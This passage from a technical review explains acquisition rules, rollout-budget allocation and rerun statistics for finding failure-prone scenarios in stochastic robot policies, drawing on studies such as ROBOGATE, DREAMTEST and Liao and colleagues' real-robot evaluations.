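Tesch and colleagues kept expected improvement but applied it to the hidden probability instead of the observed result. They were looking for a high probability of success. In a failure search, the rule becomes

EI_p(x) = ∫ (p − p_best) f(p) dp, from p = p_best to 1

Here f is the surrogate's probability density for the failure probability of scenario x, and p_best is the highest expected failure probability among the scenarios already run. With a Gaussian process classifier, the integral must be computed numerically, but it is one-dimensional however many parameters the scenario has. If G is the best scenario so far, then p_best is 0.5, and J scores 0.125 while G scores 0.006.

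Tesch tested the rule on invented functions with known success probabilities, running each search 100 times with 50 pass-or-fail experiments per run. The rule matched or beat random choice, a bandit algorithm, and standard rules applied to the classifier's hidden score, and it had no parameter to tune. The classifier converts the hidden score to a probability, with a score of 3 meaning 99.87% and a score of 4 meaning 99.997%, so the score can remain very uncertain when the probability is almost settled. As a result, rules based on the score kept sampling a broad good region and missed a narrower, better one. In a failure search, they would waste rollouts on scenarios that clearly fail almost every time.

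The real-robot experiment used a modular snake robot that had to get over a beam, with success or failure as the only feedback. The search started with no prior information, and after 20 attempts, the motion with the highest predicted chance of success took the robot over a 3.5-inch beam. For an 11-inch beam, so few motions work that Tesch expected the search to have almost nothing to guide it. He therefore used results from other obstacles as the prior, and the robot crossed on the first attempt.

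A very reliable policy creates a similar problem, because failures are too rare to guide the surrogate. The tester can search first under harsher conditions, such as dimmer light or stronger pushes, and use those results as the prior for the normal range. This helps only if the policy fails in similar places under both sets of conditions.

The value of p_best is itself an estimate. Suppose a third scenario, L, has been run once and failed. With a uniform prior its expected failure probability is 2/3, so L sets p_best. Noisy expected improvement allows for the possibility that L was a one-off:

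NEI(x) = E[max(p(x) − max p(xᵢ), 0)]

The inner maximum is over all scenarios already run, and the expectation is over the joint uncertainty in all the failure probabilities. Software estimates the expectation by drawing many plausible sets of probabilities from the surrogate and averaging the improvement across them.

If the three scenarios are unrelated, Tesch's rule scores L at 0.099 and J at 0.056, so it reruns L. Noisy expected improvement scores J at 0.057 and L at zero, because L cannot exceed a maximum that includes L. This second rule therefore never repeats a scenario, although it may pick a close neighbour. In separate experiments with noisy numerical results, Tesch found no significant difference between using the estimated best and more elaborate treatments of this kind. The next section covers when repeating a scenario is more useful.

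### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient measures how much one more rollout should improve the tester's final choice. If m(x) is the expected failure probability, its formula is

KG(x) = E[max m(x′) after a rollout in x] − max m(x′) now

where both maxima cover every scenario, including untried ones. With only G and J to choose from, the current maximum is 0.5. A failure in J would raise it to 0.667 and a pass would leave it at 0.5, so the score for J is 0.083. A rollout in G can barely change anything, and its score is 0.00025.

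With pass-or-fail data, the rule can also give every scenario a score of zero. Suppose both rollouts in L have now failed, so its expected failure probability is 0.75. A failure in J would raise J's only to 0.667. Another rollout in L would move L's to 0.8 or 0.6, and the tester would still choose L. No single rollout can change the decision, so all three scenarios score zero. Scoring several rollouts as a batch can avoid this. Five rollouts in J have a one-in-six chance of all failing, which would raise J's expected failure probability to 0.857, above L's 0.75, so the batch has a value of about 0.018.

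### Confidence bounds and information gain

An upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

UCB(x) = m(x) + β s(x)

The choice of s(x) decides whether the rule works. With β = 2, G and J tie at 1.5 if s(x) is the standard deviation of the next outcome. If s(x) is the standard deviation of the failure probability, J scores 1.08 and G scores 0.53. A score above 1 is not a probability, so Tesch also describes a version that uses a high quantile of the distribution of p. The 97.5% quantile is 0.975 for J and 0.53 for G.

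Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures how much information the next outcome would give about the model:

BALD(x) = H[y] − E[H[y | p]]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The first term is the entropy of the next outcome, and the second is the average entropy that would remain if the tester knew p. For J, the terms are 1 and 0.72 bits, so a rollout gives an expected 0.28 bits of information about p. For G, it gives 0.0007 bits.

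For a Gaussian process fitted to margins with fixed kernel settings, BALD equals ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²). If the noise variance σ² is the same everywhere, BALD ranks scenarios in the same order as the variance v(x). The rankings can differ when the noise varies, because BALD gives lower scores to scenarios with noisier rollouts.

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) counts only information about outcomes that the tester cares about. It draws target scenarios x* from a chosen distribution, such as the expected conditions of deployment, and measures how much a rollout in x should reduce the entropy of their outcomes:

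EPIG(x) = E[H[y*] − H[y* after a rollout in x]]

If J were a scenario unrelated to anything in deployment, BALD would still score it at 0.28 bits, but EPIG would score it at zero. Neither rule specifically targets failures, so a safe but unexplored region can get as many rollouts as a dangerous one. Both rules suit a tester who wants an accurate estimate of the policy's performance across scenarios.

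### A study with 2,331 real-robot evaluations

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests on robot hardware in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They adapted the VLA π0 to three tasks for a robot arm: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They ran the policy in every configuration the arm could reach, 804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. Each run took about a minute, for a total of 39 hours. An operator scored partial progress, for example from 0 to 6 on the pot task.

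They replayed these recorded results to imitate a tester with a budget of 100 trials. The first 30 configurations were random, and an acquisition rule chose the rest. They tried Gaussian processes, a mixture density network and an ensemble of four neural networks as surrogates. The acquisition rules were BALD, EPIG, the largest standard deviation, and the largest expected reduction in variance across all configurations.

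Random testing was a strong baseline, but most of the active methods matched or beat it. They typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to reach the lowest prediction error that random testing achieved in 100 trials. On a score that also rewards accurate uncertainty, they needed 50 to 65 fewer. The ensemble with BALD did best overall. For Gaussian processes, BALD also gave better uncertainty estimates than the largest-standard-deviation rule. The two rules would choose the same configurations with one noise level and fixed kernel settings, so the difference probably comes from one of the Gaussian processes averaging over several plausible kernel settings.

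The algorithm never selects a configuration twice, because it removes each one from the pool after its trial, and the recorded data had only one result per configuration anyway. Liao and colleagues assume that the policy's randomness is negligible because they saw it behave consistently when they repeated configurations. That may be true of their policy, but in the GR00T measurements described earlier, the share of variance from action noise differed greatly between two checkpoints of one model. Liao and colleagues' prediction error also levelled off above zero, and they suggest inconsistent scoring and policy randomness as possible reasons.

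The savings therefore apply to mapping a policy whose outcomes are nearly repeatable. Liao and colleagues did not count how many intermittent failures each rule found, and they recorded only one outcome for a configuration that fails 30% of the time.

They also used the map to choose where to collect new demonstrations. One strategy chose configurations where the robot was observed to do badly, and the other chose those where the surrogate confidently predicted the worst scores. In the cup task, demonstrations from the observed failures raised the average score by 0.61 points and those from the predicted failures by 0.45, even though the predicted failures started from lower scores (0.23 against 0.50).

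### Finding different kinds of failure

A rule that selects scenarios only for high failure probability can return many versions of one bug. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, add a score for novelty. They group the scenarios already run into clusters and favour candidates that lie far from every cluster or between two of them. They then keep the candidates whose predicted average risk exceeds a threshold and choose a spread-out batch from them. The risk prediction combines a surrogate model with results from a cheaper system, such as a simulator.

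In driving, manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, they report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and active-learning methods. The novelty score depends on where a scenario lies, not on its outcome, so a lucky pass cannot distort it. But they define a failure by a scenario's average risk, which can hide intermittent failures like those in scenario A. A tester could keep the novelty score and replace the average risk with p(x).

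### The boundary of a failure region

When the target is every scenario with p(x) > τ, the most useful rollouts are usually those that show which side of τ a scenario is on. The straddle rule scores a scenario by its distance from the threshold and its model uncertainty:

straddle(x) = −|m(x) − τ| + 1.96 s(x)

Another option is to pick the scenario whose side of the threshold is most uncertain. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, measure this uncertainty with the entropy of the classification. They note that the entropy depends on how the predicted range splits around the threshold, not on its width. Their simulators are deterministic, so one run shows which side a scenario is on. With a stochastic policy and τ = 0.5, the coin-flip trap returns, because G and J are each equally likely to be on either side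 and both score 1 bit.

A look-ahead rule avoids this by scoring each scenario by how much one more rollout is expected to reduce entropy. For J, another rollout would move the chance of being below the threshold from 50% to either 25% or 75%, a reduction of 0.19 bits. For G, the expected reduction is about 0.0005 bits.

With a Gaussian process classifier, calculating this gain seemed to require refitting the surrogate for every candidate and both outcomes. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found an exact shortcut. The chance that another scenario x′ is below the threshold after a rollout in x is

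- Z / Φ(a) if the rollout fails
- (Φ(b) − Z) / Φ(−a) if it passes

Φ(a) is the predicted probability that a rollout in x fails, and Φ(b) is the current probability that x′ is below the threshold. Z is the probability that both happen, given by a standard formula for two correlated normal variables. The expressions are ordinary conditional probabilities, so the rule can quickly compute how a rollout in x would change the classification of the whole scenario space.

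A rule can look ahead locally or globally. A local rule counts only what a rollout reveals about x, the scenario it tests, while a global rule adds up the gains over all scenarios. Letham and colleagues compared them on three benchmarks with two, six and eight parameters, averaging over 280 runs. With two parameters, the straddle rule and a local information rule were among the best. With eight, the local rules and the straddle rule did worse than quasi-random search, which spreads points evenly and ignores the results. Two global rules did consistently well, one that maximises the reduction in entropy and one that maximises the expected change in the estimated size of the region.

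The local rules failed because they kept choosing points at the edges of the scenario space, where uncertainty is high and each noisy outcome reduces it only slightly. On the six-parameter benchmark, 99% of the points that the local information rule chose were near an edge, compared with 47% for quasi-random search. For a robot, these would be scenarios such as the dimmest light with the cup in the farthest corner. Noise was especially severe in Letham and colleagues' tests, which came from the study of human perception. Guessing gives at least 50% correct answers in those tests, so the range is only 50 percentage points, while a single answer at their 75% threshold has a standard deviation of 43 points. At a 10% threshold, a single robot rollout has a standard deviation of 30 points and the range can be up to 100 points, so the edge problem may be milder.

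The advice to include quasi-random search in every comparison also applies to failure search. If an acquisition rule finds no more failures than evenly spread scenarios do, the surrogate is probably too poor to guide it.

### Failure probabilities below one in a million

When even the worst scenarios fail at most once in a million rollouts, pass-or-fail results give almost no information. In the search for reliable manufacturing designs described earlier, Buckingham and colleagues use a numerical result from each test and a known distribution of manufacturing errors. Their Gaussian process predicts the result for any combination of design and error, and they average over the errors to get the failure probability.

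Their first rule is a knowledge gradient on the logarithm of the failure probability, because an improvement from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ matters but is invisible on an ordinary scale. The second uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function from the surrogate and treats it as true. It finds the best design x for that function, then picks the error u that maximises

density of u × q(1 − q)

where q is the predicted probability that design x with error u fails. The q(1 − q) term doesn't lead back to coin flips here, because the test result for a given design and error is fixed and all the uncertainty is about the model.

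The more accurate version of the knowledge gradient was best or tied for best on 10 of 12 synthetic problems with 2 to 16 inputs. An approximation that checks only a fixed list of designs did about as well on problems with few inputs, but worse on those with ten or more. Thompson sampling was usually strong, though it made no progress on a ten-input problem with 1,024 local minima. The knowledge gradient took at most 30 to 40 seconds on a GPU to choose a test, which is tolerable if a rollout takes a minute.

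A failure search would reverse the goal and look for the scenario with the highest failure probability. The variable u would represent a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Buckingham and colleagues did not test such a search. It would need a simulator that gives the same margin whenever the scenario and disturbance are the same, but uncontrolled timing or GPU arithmetic can prevent that.

### Matching the rule to the target

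No study has compared all these rules on stochastic robot policies, so the choices below are based on what each formula scores highly and on the tests above.

| Target | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most failure-prone scenario | Expected improvement on p(x), or the knowledge gradient over several rollouts | Many versions of one failure |
| Region where p(x) > τ | Global look-ahead, or straddle with two or three parameters | Oversampling the edges |
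| Lowest mean margin | Noisy expected improvement, or a confidence bound with model uncertainty only | Missing rare, deep failures |
| Lowest tail margin | A confidence bound on the predicted quantile or CVaR | A surrogate that fits the tail badly |
| Intermittent failures, a < p(x) < b | Global look-ahead on whether p(x) lies between a and b | Confusing one-off failures with intermittent ones |
| Average failure rate | EPIG with targets drawn from deployment | Biased averages if the tester simply counts the failures found |
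| Extremely rare failures from a known disturbance | Knowledge gradient on log p(x) | Randomness that the tester cannot control |

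## Dividing the budget between repeats and new scenarios

An acquisition rule picks the next scenario, but the tester still has to decide how many times to run each one, and published work differs widely on this. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) ran every simulated configuration of a pick-and-place task once. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also ran each scenario once per policy, on a real tabletop arm. The Q-DEG search in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four rollouts per environment. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which deforms objects until a robot can no longer handle them, ran each shape at least 64 times in simulation. The table adds three studies from earlier sections.

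| Study | What counts as a scenario | Rollouts per scenario | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Simulated object, friction and placement | 1 | 30,000 in the two-stage campaign |
| Huang and colleagues | Arrangement of objects on a real table | 1 per policy | 90 |
| Liao and colleagues | Object position, table height and camera, real robot | 1 | 723 to 804 per task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated table with altered objects, camera and light | 4 | 800 per search |
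| Amini and colleagues | Simulated traffic scene | 10 | 1,000 for most set-ups |
| Goel and colleagues, real robot | 3D-printed deformed object | 20 or 40 | 4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Task variant | 50 | 54 |
| Goel and colleagues, simulation | Deformed object | 64, 128 or 4,096 | About 100 per search |

The number of rollouts per scenario depends on what each study treats as a scenario. Goel and colleagues ran their 64 grasps in parallel, each with the object in a different random position and orientation. If the object's position and orientation are part of the scenario, that is one rollout in each of 64 scenarios. Huang and colleagues list five runs for every task, each with a different arrangement of the objects. A success rate of 0.4 means that the robot succeeded in two of the five arrangements, but it doesn't show whether the robot would succeed in those two again.

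Huang and colleagues reran the tasks with the highest success rates on a second copy of their rig. On tasks like those in training, the average success rate was 0.49 the first time and 0.48 on the rerun. On altered tasks, it was 0.55 the first time and 0.50 on the rerun. The averages agree well, but they could agree even if different arrangements succeeded each time.

With four rollouts per environment, an observed failure rate has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. With 64, it is at most about 6 points, but Q-DEG's budget of 3,200 rollouts would then cover 50 environments instead of 800.

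### When a repeat improves the map more than a new scenario

Binois and colleagues worked out how to divide rollouts when the goal is an accurate map of the average margin. They measure accuracy with the integrated mean-square prediction error, which adds up the surrogate's model uncertainty over the whole scenario space:

I = ∫ v(x) dx

The next rollout goes wherever it will reduce I the most, which may be a scenario that the tester has already run.

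If the scenarios are unrelated and each has a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of r, a rollout in a new scenario always removes more variance than a repeat. The first rollout in a scenario lowers its variance from 1 to r/(r + 1), so it removes 1/(r + 1). The second lowers it to r/(r + 2), so it removes only r/((r + 1)(r + 2)). More noise narrows the gap. With r = 0.25, a new scenario removes 0.80 and a repeat 0.09, while with r = 10, they remove 0.091 and 0.076.

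Similarity between scenarios changes the result, because a rollout then also reduces the uncertainty about its neighbours. The reduction in I from one more rollout in scenario x is

gain(x) = ∫ c(x, x′)² dx′ / (v(x) + r(x))

where r(x) is the noise variance in x, and c(x, x′) is the covariance between the average margins of x and x′ that remains after the rollouts so far. Let G be the gain from the best available repeat. In this notation, Binois and colleagues prove that repeating is the best choice if every untried scenario x satisfies

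r(x) ≥ ∫ c(x, x′)² dx′ / G − v(x)

The right-hand side is the noise level at which a rollout in x would be exactly as useful as the best repeat.

Suppose a cup can stand on the left, in the centre or on the right of a table. The kernel value is 0.7 between neighbouring positions and 0.24 between left and right, and the tester has run the centre once. With a noise variance of 1, a second rollout in the centre removes 0.33 of variance, summed over the three positions, and a first rollout on the left removes 0.39. With a noise variance of 4, the second centre rollout removes 0.26 and the left rollout 0.23, so repeating the centre is better. Rollouts in the centre are informative about both sides, and a single very noisy one provides little of that information.

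Noise this large is ordinary for pass-or-fail results. In the invented population, the average noise variance is 1.8 times the variance between scenarios, and in a scenario that fails 30% of the time it is 18 times as large.

The condition also depends on the noise in untried scenarios. Binois and colleagues illustrate this with five tried scenarios and two possible noise curves, which agree at those five and differ in between. The best next rollout is a repeat under one curve and a new scenario under the other. The tester therefore needs a surrogate that predicts noise in untried scenarios, such as hetGP. If the noise is the same everywhere, a repeat can still be the better choice, but mostly at the edges of the scenario space.

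### Looking several rollouts ahead

Scoring one rollout at a time ignores that a new scenario can be repeated later. The look-ahead scheme of Binois and colleagues instead compares short plans. With a horizon of three, there are four plans of four rollouts each. Every plan contains exactly one new scenario, in first, second, third or last place, and fills the other places with the best repeats available at that point. The scheme calculates I at the end of each plan, and the tester carries out only the first step of the best plan. In their worked example, the best plan repeated three different scenarios and then added a new one, so the next rollout was a repeat.

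The variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the scheme can evaluate a plan without predicting the rollout results. Even with horizons of 15 or more, this takes little compute compared with refitting the surrogate. Longer horizons tend to favour repeats because more of the plans start with one. The researchers acknowledge this bias and adjust the horizon during the search.

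They propose two ways to adjust the horizon. One keeps the ratio of distinct scenarios to rollouts near a target, for example 0.2, or five rollouts per scenario on average. If the ratio is too high and the last rollout went to a new scenario, the horizon grows by one. If it is too low and the last rollout was a repeat, the horizon shrinks by one.

The other compares the repeats so far with an ideal allocation from Ankenman, Nelson and Staum's work on stochastic kriging:

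aᵢ ∝ √(r(xᵢ) Kᵢ)

aᵢ is the number of rollouts in scenario i, and Kᵢ measures how much its result influences predictions elsewhere. The horizon is drawn at random from the shortfalls, so large shortfalls encourage repeats. If two scenarios have equal influence, one that fails 30% of the time should get 4.6 times as many rollouts as one that fails 1% of the time, because √(0.21/0.0099) = 4.6.

It is safer to start with one or two rollouts per scenario, because a tester cannot take back rollouts that turn out to be unnecessary. In an example that started with five rollouts in each of 21 evenly spaced scenarios, the formula's ideal allocation gave the quiet scenarios fewer than five.

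Binois and colleagues first tested the scheme on a function of one parameter, with 500 runs and noise that varied strongly. A horizon of four and the shortfall method gave the most accurate maps, and the shortfall method used only 60 distinct scenarios, running some as many as 30 times. In a second test, with 200 runs on each of 1,000 random functions, their sequential method had the lowest prediction error when its surrogate allowed the noise to vary. With a surrogate that assumed constant noise, choosing runs one by one was not significantly better than an even grid (p = 0.096). Most of the benefit therefore came from modeling how the noise varied. A grid of 40 scenarios, each run a random number of times between one and ten, estimated the noise better than the sequential method did.

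The third test, on the simulated epidemic from the section on surrogates, gave a weaker case for repeats. After 500 runs, the error in the predicted mean was almost the same for every horizon. Longer horizons gave better scores for the predicted spread and cut the computing time from 812 to 271 seconds. If 500 rollouts take a day on a real robot, saving nine minutes matters little to the tester, but the better estimate of the spread matters.

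### Rules for finding the worst scenarios

Mapping failure rates accurately is a different goal from finding failures. If two scenarios have equal influence, the allocation formula gives one that fails 30% of the time about 1.5 times as many rollouts as one that fails 90% of the time. It also gives safe regions rollouts that would be more useful elsewhere when searching for failures.

Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chen and colleagues developed around 2000, divides rollouts so as to identify the best of a fixed list of options. For a failure search, the best option is the scenario with the highest failure probability. Let σᵢ² be the noise variance of scenario i, δᵢ the gap between its failure probability and the highest one, and b the scenario with the highest. Then

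Nᵢ ∝ σᵢ² / δᵢ² for every scenario except b

N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ² / σᵢ²), summed over the others

Suppose three scenarios fail 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. The formulas give them 34, 54 and 12 of the next 100 rollouts. The 60% scenario gets the most because it is the harder of the other two to distinguish from the 90% scenario. The mapping formula with equal influence would give them 24, 39 and 37. A tester has to estimate the true probabilities, so every scenario needs a few rollouts first. If all of a scenario's rollouts have the same outcome, its variance needs the correction described in the section on surrogates.

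Successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh analysed in 2013, starts with many options, then drops half of them in each round and doubles the rollouts for the rest. It works poorly when failures are rare. After one rollout in each of the 1,000 invented scenarios, about 33 have failed and the other 967 are tied. To keep 500, the tester would have to pick 467 of the passing scenarios at random. Narrowing to one scenario takes about ten rounds of 1,000 rollouts each. A tester could avoid most of these rollouts by keeping only the scenarios that failed in the first round.

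Other rules come from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. In a failure search, each scenario is an arm and each failure is a payout. When there are more arms than rollouts, the tester has to decide how many arms to try, and the answer depends on how many of them pay out often. In the invented population, 1% of scenarios fail 90% of the time. A tester who needs to find only one of these can run 300 random scenarios once each, then rerun each failure ten times. This takes about 400 rollouts and has a 93% chance of finding one.

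Threshold bandits instead sort every arm into those above a threshold τ and those below it. A rule by Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) runs the arm with the smallest value of

√a × (|q − τ| + ε)

where a is the number of rollouts so far, q the observed failure rate and ε a tolerance. With τ = 20% and ε = 5%, a scenario that passed its only rollout scores 0.25 and one that failed scores 0.85. The rule would therefore rerun the passing scenarios first, because a rate of 0% is closer to 20% than a rate of 100% is. A scenario would have to pass 12 times before the rule preferred one with a single failure, and for the whole invented population that means roughly 10,000 rollouts.

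This order reverses if the tester knows how failure rates are distributed across scenarios. The chance that a scenario fails more than 20% of the time is 3.7% after one pass and 72% after one failure. The scenarios that failed are the uncertain ones, so the next rollouts should go to them. The tester can estimate such probabilities from the pilot study.

### One rollout each, then repeats for the failures

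Suppose the tester runs all 1,000 invented scenarios once and then reruns each failure ten times. The first round produces 33.4 failures on average, so the second takes 334 rollouts and the total is about 1,334. The tester keeps a scenario if at least three of the ten new rollouts fail. (The next section covers the statistics of such a rule.) A scenario that fails 90% of the time is almost certain to meet it, one that fails 30% of the time does so with probability 0.62, and one that fails 1% of the time does so about once in 9,000 attempts. The expected number of confirmed scenarios is

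9 × 1.00 + 15 × 0.62 + 9.4 × 0.0001 ≈ 18

If the tester instead ran 133 random scenarios ten times each, the total number of rollouts would be almost the same, but only about five scenarios would meet the rule. Most of the difference comes from the 940 scenarios that nearly always pass. The second design runs each one it draws ten times, while the first usually runs it once.

Designs between these two extremes also do worse than starting with a single rollout per scenario. In the table, the tester runs each scenario a few times, runs it ten more times if any of those rollouts fail, and stops after about 1,334 rollouts.

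| First rollouts per scenario | Scenarios tried | Scenarios confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 525 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 275 | 9.2 |
| 10, with no second round | 133 | 5.5 |

The single-rollout design still misses many bad scenarios. Of the 60 that fail 30% or 90% of the time, 36 pass the first round, and the second round misses about six more. Rerunning the scenarios that passed would find some of the missed ones, but only 3.7% of those that passed are bad, compared with 6% of untried scenarios. The next rollout is therefore better used on an untried scenario, as long as any remain.

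The second round can also use fewer rollouts without changing any verdict. The tester can stop testing a scenario after three failures, when it has met the rule, or after eight passes, when it no longer can. This cuts the second round from 334 rollouts to about 224. Stopping early distorts the estimated failure rate, because the stopping point depends on the results, so a tester who also wants the rate should finish all ten rollouts.

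These calculations treat every scenario as unrelated to the others. If a surrogate shows that a neighbouring scenario is almost identical to the one that failed, running the neighbour is nearly as informative as a repeat and also covers new ground. But the tester may not be able to interpret the result. If the cup falls at one position and stays up 1 cm to the left, either the policy is random or a sharp boundary lies between the two positions, and only a repeat at the first position can distinguish these explanations.

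### Set-up costs and parallel rollouts

So far, each rollout has counted equally against the budget. In practice, preparing a new scenario can take longer than running it. Goel and colleagues needed 22 seconds to compute each deformed shape, or 37 minutes for 100 shapes, which is about as long as their fastest searches took in total. They had dropped a step that would have raised the time to 10 minutes per shape. For their real-robot tests they had to 3D-print the shapes, which is a good reason to grasp or insert each one 20 or 40 times.

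The next table covers the same four designs, but adds the effort of setting up each new scenario, measured in rollouts. Each entry is the total effort per confirmed scenario, assuming that the tester reruns a failure while the scenario is still in place.

| First rollouts per scenario | No set-up cost | Set-up costs 5 rollouts | Set-up costs 20 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 347 | 1,168 |
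| 2 | 99 | 294 | 879 |
| 4 | 145 | 294 | 743 |
| 10, with no second round | 244 | 366 | 732 |

If setting up a scenario takes as much of the budget as five rollouts, it is best to start with two to four rollouts per scenario. If it takes as much as 20, it is better to run each scenario about as many times as the confirmation rule requires. Repeats run in one sitting share the same lighting, temperature and state of wear, so rerunning a few scenarios on another day helps check whether those conditions affected the results.

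On many real robots, a repeat takes as much work as a new scenario. Before every trial, Huang and colleagues overlay the live camera picture on a reference image and move the objects until the two match. This is necessary whether the arrangement is old or new, so the first column of the table applies, and it is best to start with one rollout per scenario.

Parallel simulation also changes how long each design takes. If a GPU runs 64 rollouts at once and each can use a different scenario, the single-rollout design takes 16 batches for the first round and six for the second. If all 64 must share one scenario, the same 22 batches cover only 22 scenarios, and on average 1.3 of them are among the 60 bad ones. Supporting different scenarios in the same batch is worth some programming effort, even if loading them takes longer.

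The tester also has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. Zhao and colleagues run eight environments four times each between updates, which leaves 100 updates in a budget of 3,200 rollouts. Many acquisition rules would fill the batch with near-copies of the highest-scoring scenario. A tester using a Gaussian process with fixed noise settings can avoid this by updating the variance after each pick as if the rollout had already finished. This works because the variance depends on which scenarios are run and not on their results, which is also why the look-ahead scheme takes little compute.

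Rollouts in a batch may also finish at different times. In Kim's simulations they took between 1 and 15 seconds, and successful rollouts ended sooner than failed ones. A tester who refits the surrogate before the slowest rollouts finish would therefore see a disproportionate share of successes.

### Two stages in ROBOGATE

Kim's paper on ROBOGATE, a company's tool for testing robots before deployment, describes a large two-stage campaign in detail. The policy was a scripted pick-and-place controller, so it has none of the action noise of a learned policy. In the first stage, Kim ran each of two simulated arms 10,000 times, spreading the runs evenly over the settings. The Franka arm, with a two-finger gripper, succeeded in 33.3% of its runs, and the UR5e, with a suction gripper, in 74.3%.

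The second stage added 10,000 runs for the Franka arm. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter, such as friction or mass, into ten bins, calculated the success rate in each, and treated bins with rates between 30% and 70% as the boundary. Kim sampled the new runs from the range between the lowest and highest of these bins and used 30% of them for heavy, slippery objects, where the success rate changed fastest. Together, the two stages' 30,000 runs took under 14 hours on one graphics card, or about 1.6 seconds each.

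The second stage contains only new configurations near the boundary, with no repeats. That is reasonable for fitting a logistic regression that predicts the chance of failure from the settings, because the model pools all the runs and a new configuration helps it about as much as a repeat would. Kim judges the model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both stages.

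That gain is weak evidence for the two-stage design. Kim also compares three designs with 20,000 runs each and gives the even-spread one an AUC of 0.754, the same as for the first stage's 10,000 runs, but the paper lists no 20,000-run even-spread campaign for this arm. The 0.760 for a design that samples only near the boundary is an estimate. The 0.780 also comes from the combined data, in which half the runs have a success rate of 63.9% instead of 33.3%. AUC depends on the mix of runs, so it can rise even if the predictions for each configuration are no better.

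The boundary search was not very precise. In the second stage, 31.1% of runs fell in the zone with a success rate of 30% to 70%, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from spreading runs evenly over the narrowed ranges. This may be partly because the method analyzes one parameter at a time. A friction bin with a 50% success rate could contain light objects that always succeed and heavy ones that always fail, with no intermittent failures.

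Kim attributes the modest AUC partly to variation between identical runs and estimates that even a perfect model would reach only about 0.85 to 0.90. With one rollout per configuration, it is impossible to separate that variation from the shortcomings of a simple model. Rerunning 500 configurations with fresh randomness would have measured the variation directly and added less than 2% to the campaign's rollouts.

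The paper turns the fitted model into a rule for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 0.1 kg object this gives 0.43, which matches the paper. For a 1 kg object it gives 0.82, but the paper's text says 0.62, so anyone using the rule as an operating limit should first check it against the data.

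The 30% to 70% band would also suit few policies that are close to deployment. A policy that fails in 3.34% of rollouts may have no bin with a success rate below 70%, in which case the algorithm falls back on preset ranges. A tester could instead look for bins with failure rates of, say, 5% to 50%. At the other extreme, Kim ran seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 scenarios, and all of them failed every time, although the scripted controller passed every time. One of the seven, a fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts on LIBERO, which uses a different simulator. Dividing the budget differently doesn't help with a result like that, because the tester first has to find out whether the policy or the test set-up is at fault.

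### A decision procedure

The steps below assume a pilot study like the one in the section on measuring noise. The numbers come from the invented population, so a tester should redo the arithmetic with estimates from their own pilot.

1. If identical rollouts almost never disagreed in the pilot, run every scenario once.
2. If the goal is an accurate map of the margin, start with one or two rollouts per scenario and a surrogate that allows the noise to vary. Then choose between repeats and new scenarios by the integrated prediction error, looking a few rollouts ahead.
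3. If the goal is a list of failing scenarios, choose the number of first rollouts from the set-up cost. Use one if a new scenario costs no more than a repeat, two to four if the set-up costs about five rollouts, and up to ten if it costs 20 or more.
4. Rerun every scenario that failed, and stop as soon as further rollouts cannot change the verdict. Leave the passing scenarios alone while untried ones remain.
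5. If a surrogate predicts well on held-out scenarios, use it to choose the new ones. Otherwise spread them evenly.
6. If only the worst scenario matters, apply optimal computing budget allocation to the few that survive step 4.
7. When rollouts run in parallel, put different scenarios in the slots during the first round and save the repeats for later batches.
8. Set aside part of the budget for reruns before starting. In the invented population, they took a quarter of all rollouts.

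## Testing whether a found failure recurs

A failure search keeps the scenarios in which the robot did worst, including some in which it did badly only by chance. Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse, because the top scorers in a noisy ranking usually do less well when measured again. After one rollout of each scenario in the invented population, about 33 scenarios have failed, so their observed failure rate is 100%. When rerun, they fail only 38% of the time on average, and 28% of them are one-offs.

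Running each scenario more often weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the tester runs all 1,000 scenarios four times each and keeps the 85 or so that fail at least once, the kept scenarios have an average observed failure rate of 39% and an average true rate of 24%.

The effect can also make a useless repair look successful. If an engineer retrains the policy on the 33 failures and the retraining changes nothing, about 21 of the 33 scenarios will pass when each is rerun once. To avoid being misled, the engineer has to rerun the old policy too and compare the two sets of new results.

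### Reruns of logged failures

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran scenarios from the training logs of three simulated agents, one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid robot upright, and one that drives around a track. Earlier studies had assumed that the finished agent would pass and fail the same scenarios as in the log. Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent once in each scenario and compared the results with the log.

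| Agent | Scenarios rerun | Logged failures that passed | Logged passes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 (about 60% of logged failures) | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 (about 59%) | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 (about 38%) | 291 |

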